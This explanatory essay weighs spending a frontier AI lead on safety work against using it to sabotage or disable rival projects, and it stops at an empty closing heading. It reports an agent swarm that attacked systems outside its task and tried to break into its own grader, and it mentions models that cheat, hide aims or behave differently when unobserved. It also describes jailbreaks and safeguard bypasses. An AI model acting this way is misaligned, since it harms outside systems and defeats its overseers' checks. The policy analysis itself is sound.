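# Spending a frontier AI lead on safety work versus on decisive action against rivals

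## What an AI lead is and what it can be used for

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, called frontier systems. The American ones, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are ahead of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. A developer that is ahead, or the government of its country, has some room to do something other than race. It can slow down and use the time to make its systems safe. It can also use its advantage to stop the projects behind it, on the theory that a less careful rival would otherwise build something dangerous a few months later. Since 2024, strategists and the companies themselves have argued over which use is better and whether the lead is long enough for either.

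In this debate, a lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present AI capability, usually counted in months. Spending (or burning) a lead means using part of that time for something other than staying ahead, which lets the follower get closer. The reserve is the part the leader keeps in order to stay ahead. The comparison with money is loose because the size of a lead is a guess about the follower's future progress.

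### Who is ahead of whom

People say "the lead" of at least three gaps, and the gaps differ a good deal in size.

The leading AI company is barely ahead of the next one. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that on 23 October 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place at 169, with Google's newest at 166. Epoch AI had found earlier in the year that a gap of eight points corresponded to a delay of about four months, so three points is roughly six weeks. Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. By 26 November, Anthropic and OpenAI were both at 174, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The order also depends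 on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

The gap between the United States and China is wider. Dan Wang (2026), in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American laboratories six to nine months ahead in November. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives a more cautious estimate of "at least several months", and adds that a lead of 12 to 24 months is within reach by 2028 if the United States tightens its controls on chips and on the copying of American models. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies those controls would hold back, so the 12-to-24-month figure is best read as a goal.

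The third gap separates closed models from open-weight ones. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Closed developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, whereas open-weight developers publish them for download. This gap matters for safety because developers cannot recall published weights and users can remove the safeguards. Outsiders have measured this gap more carefully than the others.

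The most recent measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took the score of the best open-weight model and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. The gap was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

The open-weight gap is an imperfect measure of the gap between countries, though writers often use it as one because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon, an American company with American chips, is about three months behind a Chinese company on this list, so a company's position doesn't always reflect its country's. Anthropic also notes that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models closed, and a count of downloadable models misses those.

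### Why the estimates differ

In cybersecurity, open-weight models trail closed ones by about twice Raschka's three months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry compared models on a version of Epoch's index built only from security tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between a closed model from March (157) and two from April (162 and 165). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of those scores rest on only a few tests.

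The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a somewhat shorter figure in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short security tasks, the best open-weight model at the time matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where an attack takes dozens of steps in sequence, the same model got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. Still, open models may be further behind on long problems than their results on short ones suggest.

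Public tests also seem to understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of about 110 results on 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind where the test questions are public and 8 to 10 months behind where they are private. One would expect this pattern if developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see.

Some estimates measure the lead in performance or computing power instead of months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the American advantage in performance at about 3 percent in October. A percentage like this means little until it is converted into time. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 8 percent below the best closed model, which is the same gap as the 93 days. Wang also counts computing power, or compute, of which the United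 States has about seven times as much as China. That ratio is more useful for judging how the lead will change than for measuring how long it is now.

Then there is a problem with the way everyone measures. A lead, as defined above, looks forward: how long will the follower take to get here? The measurements look backward, to when the leader was where the follower is now. The two agree only if the follower covers the ground at the speed the leader did. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has figures that show how much this can matter. They use the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. The best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. The backward-looking lag is then

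lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio) = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

But open models have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. At that pace they would need 3.9 × log₂(1.74), or about 3.1 months, to reach today's closed level. The same data therefore support a lead of either four and a half months or three, and three is the relevant number for someone deciding whether to slow down.

Two smaller factors distort measured leads in other directions. The first is the timing of releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, because time had passed. The second is that all these comparisons use released models. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka points out, so a company that holds back its best system could have a longer lead than outsiders can tell.

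### Why a month may count for more than it did

All of this assumes that a month always represents the same amount of progress. That may change, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces the next AI systems. The end point, at which AI systems do essentially all of that research and each advance speeds up the next, is called recursive self-improvement.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, spent several months studying the pace of progress inside Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further,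 according to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that study, reckons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The findings cover only one company, the range is wide, and the extrapolation depends on the acceleration compounding.

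Even without compounding, if AI progress doubled in speed, a six-month lead would cover as much progress as a year-long lead did before. By Mozilla's measure, a lag of 4.4 months now means that the leader's models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the follower's. If the leader's doubling time halved, the same lag would mean tasks three times as long. A follower a few months behind could then face a qualitatively different system, and a leader that paused for those months would give up more progress.

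It is less clear whether the lead will also get longer in months. Anthropic argues that it will, since more compute allows more experiments, the experiments yield better methods, and better models then help to build their successors. But Anthropic also complains in the same paper that Chinese laboratories use American models as tools in their own research. To the extent that they can do this, their research speeds up too, and a larger gap in capability might take no longer to close than a small one does today.

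### Using the time for safety work

Safety work is the research, testing and security meant to make an AI system do what its developers intend and to show that it does. Its central part is alignment, which means getting the system to have the aims its developers intend, including when no one is watching it.

Some of the extra time would go into testing before release. Developers check whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards withstand attack, and the results vary widely with the care taken. In one US government test, cited by Anthropic, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, against 8 percent for American models. More of the time would go into harder questions, such as whether the model behaves differently when it believes nobody is checking, and whether its internal workings show an aim that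 its answers conceal. When researchers find such a fault, they have to trace the cause, retrain the model and test it again, and they can't know in advance how many rounds they will need. A careful developer would also monitor the AI agents that do its own research, since a fault in those could pass into the next model. Safety work also includes protecting the weights against theft, which, unlike most safety work, helps to preserve the lead.

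Nobody has a schedule for this. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called in November 2026 for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Meeting that condition might take three months or several years.

In one recent case, a company used a lead for protection, though of a different sort. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar, and they found more than 10,000 flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that a model with comparable abilities, GLM-5.3, was available to everyone about five months after Mythos Preview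 was announced, and that simple techniques got round its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. AISI also sees the open-weight gap as preparation time for defenders.

Anthropic gave up little or nothing of its lead by doing this, though, because it restricted access to one model and went on building others. By October its best score on Epoch's security index had risen from 165 to 171. The defenders used months that the followers needed to catch up anyway. Slowing the development of new models to study them would give up more of a lead, and the Mythos case is not evidence that a company would do it.

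### Using the time for decisive action

Decisive action is a step by the leader that ends or suspends the competition by stopping, disabling or coercing rival AI projects. These steps differ in how violent they are, who could take them, and how large an AI lead they require.

Economic pressure is the mildest option. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic wants it to also stop smuggling, close off the use of American chips in foreign data centres, restrict chipmaking equipment, and punish distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. These measures would slow Chinese laboratories and lengthen the lead, but they would not end the competition, so alone they fall short of decisive action. They come closer if a government threatens rivals with them and offers relief only to those that halt. Such pressure depends on control of the chip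 supply and hardly at all on having the better AI.

Sabotage means covertly damaging a rival's data centres, equipment or software. A lead in cybersecurity could make this easier, which is one reason the gap in that field gets so much attention. Sabotage would probably delay a well-funded project rather than end it, and a rival that discovered the source could retaliate with sabotage of its own. Military force is a further step, and means attacking the facilities or openly threatening to do so. Either would risk a general war if the rival were a nuclear-armed state.

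The most extreme use of a lead is a pivotal act, a term associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It means a single decisive action, usually carried out with advanced AI, that removes the danger of someone else building unsafe AI. One example would be using an AI system to disable every competing project at once and keep new ones from starting. No existing system could do this. It would require a very large gap in capability and an AI that its makers could trust with enormous power, so some of the safety work would have to come first.

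A company can do safety work on its own, but it cannot lawfully impose an embargo or bomb a data centre, and it would need its government for nearly every kind of decisive action other than a pivotal act. So the gap of a few weeks between Anthropic and OpenAI limits how long either can slow down alone without falling too far behind, while decisive action against China relies on the lead the US has over it.

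Suppose a leader is twelve months ahead, which is more than any current estimate and the low end of what Anthropic hopes for by 2028. It cannot use all twelve months for both safety work and decisive action. If it slows down for eight months to study its systems, its rival will be about four months behind when the study ends. Decisive action and any reserve the leader wants to keep must then both come out of those four months. If it acts first, it may have to rely on AI systems it has not had time to check.

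## The case for spending the lead on making AI safe

People who want to spend a lead on safety mostly want to save it until AI systems can nearly do AI research by themselves, because the systems then become much harder to check, and a rival close behind makes it much harder to pause and examine them. The best-known statement of this view is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), published a few months after he worked on alignment at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for versions of it since early 2025.

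### Why Aschenbrenner wants a lead of years

Aschenbrenner starts from the forecast that once AI systems can do the work of an AI researcher, a company could run a hundred million of them and make a decade of improvements in algorithms in about a year. He calls this an intelligence explosion, another name for rapid recursive self-improvement. He expects it to end in superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best human experts.

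Developers now align their models largely by having people judge the answers, but people can't judge the work of something far cleverer than them. Aschenbrenner thinks that improved versions of today's methods will mostly work on systems slightly above human level. His plan is to make those systems trustworthy enough to do alignment research, have them work out how to align the next, more capable ones, and repeat. Before each tenfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, developers would need very high confidence that their methods would still work.

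He expects this to take extra time at some critical moments, when the measurements look ambiguous and nobody quite understands what the models are doing, and he gives delays of three and six months as examples. A leader could hold back its next training run for that long, or continue more slowly by moving a large part of its compute from making models more capable to making them safe.

In his view, whether the United States could take time for safety depends on its lead over China. With a lead of one or two months, it would race through the intelligence explosion, because any pause might let China reach superintelligence first. A lead of one or two years would give it "a reasonable margin to get safety right", and it could "cash in" parts of the lead as needed. Six months of extra alignment work would use a quarter of a two-year lead but outlast a two-month lead by four months. If superintelligence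 made new weapons of mass destruction possible, he would also want time for AI systems to work on defences before anyone used such weapons, and officials would need time to make decisions about a technology that was changing every week.

If the intelligence explosion fits a decade of progress into a year, each month brings about ten months of ordinary progress, and Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could plausibly be decisive militarily. That helps his case, because the part of the lead held in reserve could then be fairly small, leaving most of a two-year lead to spend on safety. But the same speed makes a wrong estimate of the lead very dangerous. A government that thought it was two years ahead but was really eight months ahead would have two months left after a six-month delay, which is the tight race he most wants to avoid.

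He also wants the United States to use the lead it holds in reserve to enforce safety norms on other countries. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they gave up building superintelligence. American military power would back the deal. Part of his plan therefore goes beyond safety work and comes close to coercion.

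### Security and a government project

Spending the lead on safety works only if China cannot steal what the leader has built. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, but he thought their security was about as good as an ordinary start-up's. He worried about theft of model weights, but at the time he worried more about theft of the methods used to produce them. He estimated that stealing those methods would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger, whereas he thought American chip controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold. Theft of the weights of an automated AI researcher would be worse still. China could then start its own intelligence explosion and finish first if it took less care, and an American pause for safety would help it do so.

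Strict security also slows research, which some people object to. Aschenbrenner answers that the country is better off with research that runs at 90 percent of full speed and stays in America than with faster research that China copies immediately. But a single company that slows down by 10 percent falls behind its American competitors, so he calls the situation a tragedy of the commons.

Aschenbrenner argues that Western laboratories will have to coordinate if the United States is to "spend some of our lead" on safety work. The leading American companies are only weeks apart, so any one that stopped alone for six months would fall behind the others. This is a large part of why he wants a government project, which he expects by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would more or less voluntarily merge, and their core researchers would move to a secure site. One chain of command would then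 decide when to delay, and only the country's lead over its rivals would matter. The government would also vet staff and provide help from the intelligence services. Without that support, he thinks, no company can keep out a determined state.

Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government would do this well. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his predictions, rates them as more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Looser export controls and commercial deals have taken the place of the security response he expected. The review also holds that research on deceptive behaviour in AI models has weakened his optimism about safety. Six months is a sensible allowance for safety work only if alignment is as tractable as he thought, with plenty of easy progress still to make.

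### Amodei's argument from chips

In an early 2025 interview with the podcast ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on making its own systems safe. He accepted the standard objection to American AI safety laws, which is that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, but he thought a lead would let the United States slow down without falling behind. A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up, but then it has less time to be careful. Export controls on chips lengthen the lead by slowing the rival instead, so in principle they add months without taking any from safety work. Amodei allowed that this approach might be futile, but it was his best guess at how to stay ahead and be careful at once.

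In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April, Amodei applied this reasoning to one kind of safety work, interpretability, which is the attempt to understand what goes on inside an AI model. Training produces a model's inner mechanism as billions of numbers that nobody designed, and developers mostly learn what a model is like by watching what it does. This is a poor way to look for deception, because a deceptive model would behave well in tests. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. If researchers could read the mechanism, they would have an independent check, and he hopes for something like an MRI scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power.

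Interpretability research had made some progress. Anthropic's researchers had identified over 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized commercial model, and had begun to trace how a model combines them to reach an answer. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some of them using interpretability tools. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the researchers had mapped a few percent at most.

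Amodei thought that AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, whereas a reliable way to scan models for problems might take five to ten years. Anthropic hoped to detect most problems in its models by 2027, which would be just in time or slightly late. With chip controls, he argued, democracies would be clearly ahead as they approached such powerful systems, and could "spend" part of that lead on improving interpretability before going further, "while still defeating our authoritarian adversaries". He believed that good controls could give them a lead of one or two years, and that even this might determine whether a working scan existed when it was needed. He noted that researchers had learned to trace a model's thoughts and identify millions of its concepts only within the past year. Without controls, he expected the United States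 and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, in which case neither would slow down.

Defeating the adversaries is a large thing to put in a subordinate clause. It assumes that enough of the lead remains after the spending, and Amodei never gives the size of that reserve. If L is the lead between the countries and R is the reserve, both in months, the time available for safety work is

S = L − R.

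His example on ChinaTalk had L at 24 and S at 6, which leaves a reserve of 18 months. If the United States needed that much, a one-year lead would leave nothing for safety, yet in April he thought a one-year lead could make the difference. He must have had a smaller reserve in mind by then, but how much smaller is unclear and would depend on what he meant by defeat. Keeping a commercial advantage might require a reserve of a few weeks, while a military advantage that could deter or compel China might require a much longer one.

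Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's more recent writing. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities it is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics matter so much in war. If they continue to matter, R might have to be very large, or a lead in models might not be enough at any size.

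### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, Washington has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. When an American company makes an advance on the scale of Claude Mythos Preview, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Washington has left loopholes open or widened them, and Chinese developers are only a few months behind. They make up for the gap by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

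Anthropic's discussion of safety there is mostly about competitive pressure. It argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies in both countries will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing. It adds that only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also thinks that talks with China about safety are more likely to make progress if the American lead is large.

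The evidence that such a lead is within reach is mainly about chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

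It is harder to translate a compute advantage into months of lead. Dan Wang estimates that the United States already has about seven times China's compute but leads by only six to nine months. Raising the ratio from seven to eleven wouldn't obviously double the lead. Anthropic replies that Chinese laboratories keep up by evading the controls and by distillation, so closing those routes would extend the lead more than the ratio suggests. That may be right, but the routes were still open that summer. In July, Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported the company's warning that distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap rapidly. If the warning was correct, the lead was shrinking two months after Anthropic had described a much longer one as achievable.

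In the good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so nobody is spending much of it. American companies keep releasing far more powerful models, and the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set the rules for AI and more influence over Beijing. The demand that the leader itself slow down comes from Amodei's essays.

### From spending a lead to slowing down together

Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development on 12 September 2026. The same day, Puel (2026) recalled in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had still thought it fundamentally impossible to slow or stop AI development, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

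In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to break into the system that graded its performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could take over the entire internet by turning other people's computers into a network under its control. In early 2025 he had told people who wanted a pause that they first needed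 to find compelling evidence of danger, and he now thought the industry had accidentally produced some.

He thought the extra time should go to studying models that can already misbehave. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat and carry out attacks, so researchers can use them to learn how such behaviour arises and what prevents it. If he is right, a month of delay is more useful the closer models are to the dangerous ones, which is also why Aschenbrenner wants his delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. This is a good reason to hold on to a lead until late, but a month of delay then also means giving up more progress, when the rival has every reason to press on.

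Amodei proposes to slow down in three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, from METR for example, the kind of access that an employee has. They check how the company trains its models as well as the finished product, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
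2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying it seriously.

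A company has little reason to slow down if all it has is a competitor's promise to do the same. Embedded evaluators wouldn't create more time for safety work by themselves, but they could confirm from inside the competitor's offices that it was keeping its promise. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff for similar reasons. Amodei isn't asking anyone to halt training, and he expects progress would still seem fast.

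He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. His condition is that the companies get this time through coordination, without giving up their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

This differs from his 2025 proposal, in which the leader would use some of its lead for safety work. Now everyone would slow down together, and ideally nobody would lose ground. This could work among American companies, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all take an extra year and still finish in the same order. It is harder with China, because if Chinese developers keep their pace, each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month. If American companies took 24 months to reach the critical level instead of 12, Chinese developers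 would have 12 more months to catch up. An extra year or two would therefore use up 12 to 24 months of lead, which is all of the lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 and more than the United States has today. American companies can't delay that long and keep their lead unless China slows down too.

Amodei has two ways to bring that about. One is chip controls. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also used his September essay to ask Washington for much the same controls that Anthropic had called for in May. The other is an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

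These two aims interfere with each other. Beijing dismissed the September essay as a Cold War script. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. Amodei's condition requires something close to that. If China refuses, chip controls alone would have to slow Chinese developers about as much as the Americans were slowing themselves.

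The difficulty is smaller at home, since Congress can bind every American company at once. Amodei had made this point on ChinaTalk, where he contrasted the domestic situation with the "Hobbesian international anarchy" between the United States and China. The November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Such a law would achieve much of what Aschenbrenner wanted from a merger of the laboratories, because no American company would fall behind the others by being careful, and it would leave the companies in private hands.

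### What has to be true

The argument works only if the lead between countries is longer than the reserve. Both men write about leads of one or two years, but the recent estimate is six to nine months. A six-month reserve would leave zero to three months for safety work. Even if the United States kept no reserve, Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would use at least two-thirds of the lead. The policies Anthropic wants might change these figures by 2028, but AI systems may be doing most AI research before then.

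The lead also has to last while the leader is using it. Aschenbrenner imagines officials debating whether to delay a training run by three months when intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead with its own intelligence explosion. This news would completely change how long it makes sense to delay. Worse, the officials might not learn of the theft until the delay was over.

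The extra time also has to make AI safer. Neither man derives his figure; the six months are an illustration, and the "extra year or two" rests on the observation that there is now a great deal to study. The best evidence for either figure is still the progress that interpretability researchers made in the year before April 2025, which shows that a year can matter a good deal but not that one more would be enough. Aschenbrenner could reply that automated researchers might fit many years of alignment work into a few months, but developers would first have to know that they could trust those researchers' results, and establishing that is a large part of the reason for wanting the extra months.

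Finally, spending the lead on safety requires someone to be willing to stop. In 2024 Aschenbrenner saw little willingness in any laboratory to make sacrifices for safety, which is one reason he wanted the government to decide. The following year Amodei proposed spending part of the lead, but wrote in a footnote to that proposal that he was "quite skeptical" that any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democratic countries.

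## The case for using the lead to stop or disable rivals

Suppose the United States gets the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted, spends six months of it on alignment, and succeeds in building a powerful AI system that does what its developers intend. Eighteen months later, a rival that skipped the alignment work reaches the same capability, and nobody knows what its system will do. People who favour decisive action argue that safety work makes the leader's own AI safe but only postpones the danger from everyone else's, so the leader has to use its lead to end the competition.

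A delay can still be useful, and the five months between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 helped defenders. But the argument for decisive action is about AI so capable that a single unsafe system could do irreversible harm before anyone could repair anything.

The case for stopping rivals depends largely on whether a safe AI could protect everyone from unsafe ones built later. If it could, the leader could leave its rivals alone. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project says he expects that kind of defence to work against most criminals and terrorists, because the defenders would have more money and better AI. He makes an exception for biological weapons, because one terrorist with a good enough pathogen might succeed however strong the defenders are. Anyone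 who thinks a rogue AI would be more like the pathogen than like an ordinary criminal has a reason to stop rival projects before they finish.

### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Yudkowsky expected that two years after the first project could build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others could too. Because chips are widely available and methods keep improving, groups with less and less computing power would follow. A leader that held back, or built only a weak and harmless system, would therefore change very little.

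The number of projects matters even if each is fairly careful. Suppose each of the six has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47 percent.

The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, and real projects would share methods and therefore mistakes. But if the leader halves its risk to 5 percent, the total risk falls only to about 44 percent. Careful work by one project does little to reduce the total unless the others adopt it or stop.

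Yudkowsky concluded that while only one or a few projects have AGI, one of them has to use it for a pivotal act. His usual example, recorded in the wiki entry *Pivotal act*, is to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on, and do nothing else. He offers this as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires, not as a recommendation, and says the acts he knows of are all too far outside acceptable politics to propose seriously.

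His own definition goes beyond attacks on rivals to include any deliberate achievement that decisively settles matters for the better or makes a good outcome far more likely. One of his examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar month they would have over 800 years to work on alignment, so a lead far too short for ordinary researchers would be more than enough for them. Rivals could carry on as before, but their progress would no longer determine whether there was enough time to solve alignment.

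Under either version, a modest delay isn't pivotal. Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which some cards are superintelligences, good or bad. Dealing 1 percent more slowly leaves the same cards in the deck. By this standard, most current government measures against Chinese developers, including chip controls, are far from pivotal.

### How much lead it needs

The leading developer has to align its AI before using it to stop rivals, and a careless competitor can move faster by skipping that work. Yudkowsky thinks the developer can't avoid the work by using a weaker system, because any AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone else.

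In an article for Arbital, a reference site on alignment theory, he put a number on this. He compared a careless project with a responsible one that hurries where it can, both with the same ideas and similar computing power. He expected the responsible project to take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project needs T months, the extra time A is therefore at least

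A = min(T/2, 24).

The responsible project then also needs P months to prepare and carry out the act, so its lead L over the careless project has to satisfy

L ≥ A + P.

If the careless project needs three years, the responsible one must be at least a year and a half ahead to have time to do anything with its AI. If the careless project needs only a year, six months might be enough. This is a low bar, since Yudkowsky counted a project as responsible if it had more than a 25 percent chance of success. Nate Soares, who was running MIRI in 2022, also expected a careful team to need a lead, and that year he listed things that could force the team to use it up.

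No company has a lead close to that size, and Anthropic and OpenAI are level. The American lead over China is six to nine months, which would just cover A if AI research had sped up so much that the careless project needed only 12 to 18 months after the two paths divided. That might leave no time for P. A sufficiently powerful AI may be able to carry out the act itself in days if it uses nanomachines, but any act that depends on persuading a government would take much longer.

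MIRI no longer looks to this route. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), writing for its technical governance team, instead propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous AI development. Soares explained some of his reasons in 2026, in comments collected by Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He expects people who use AI to help with alignment work to converge on wrong answers and to push ahead when they should back off. He still thinks that someone has to stop the competition, but he no longer expects a trustworthy AI to arrive in time to do it.

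### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, criticized the pivotal act in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He disputed the idea that the best way to reduce extinction risk is to help a team with safe AGI shut down all other AGI projects by force. His definition of force included non-violent means, such as hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data or threatening them until they gave up.

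Critch objected that a plan to stop or disable rivals does harm from the day a team adopts it, although supporters treat the act as something the team does at the end, once it has the AI. The team has to recruit people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions will be reluctant to cooperate with the team. As it grows, its members will start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If it does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves, and may act rashly. Competitors who learn of the plan have good reason to hurry too, because the team that finishes second gets shut down. All of this would shorten the lead the plan depends on.

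Supporters can rightly reply that a damaged reputation matters little if the alternative is extinction, but Critch mainly objects that distrust and haste make extinction more likely. Secrecy would be a better answer, but it would have to last for years in an industry where staff constantly move between competitors. Yudkowsky has discussed the idea in public, so competitors know that some people in the field think this way. Critch found it fortunate that the successful AI companies did not seem to share the philosophy.

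Supporters also assume that nobody else will stop the rivals. Critch thought legitimate institutions could. A team whose AI was powerful enough to disable every rival could presumably also show governments that the danger was real, and governments can restrict hardware and close laboratories by law. In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he accepted that humanity might need to pivot towards a different future but argued that many people and institutions could bring this about through separate acts. He admitted that coordinating them would take more effort, but nobody would have to take such an extreme risk.

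Yudkowsky was unconvinced, according to a reader's summary of the exchange in the comments on the essay. He holds that anything that would work lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies people now consider acceptable. Critch had offered an "AI immune system" as an example of a gradual and respectable solution, and Yudkowsky denied that it was one. To stop an unsafe AI on a stranger's computers, such a system would have to monitor those computers and be able to shut them down, even if their owner or government objected. It would have more legitimacy if many institutions built it together, but it would still have to override the ones that refused.

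Other defenders of the pivotal act reject the objection that single heroic acts never resolve complex situations and that history offers no example of one that did. They answer that such a rule could hold in every other case even if AGI were the one exception, so it can't be used to show whether AGI is an exception. They are right about that, but their answer doesn't apply to Critch's points about hiring, trust and haste. Those are predictions about how people will behave towards a team with such a plan, and the novelty of the technology gives no reason to expect people to behave differently.

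His proposal also needs a lead. After a team demonstrates a dangerous AI to a government, officials need time to check the demonstration, agree on a response and carry it out, while trailing projects keep working. If that took a year, the leader would need a year's lead or some way to make the others wait. A government can impose a wait only on companies in its own country, which is why the other versions of the argument are about states.

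### Military superiority first, terms afterwards

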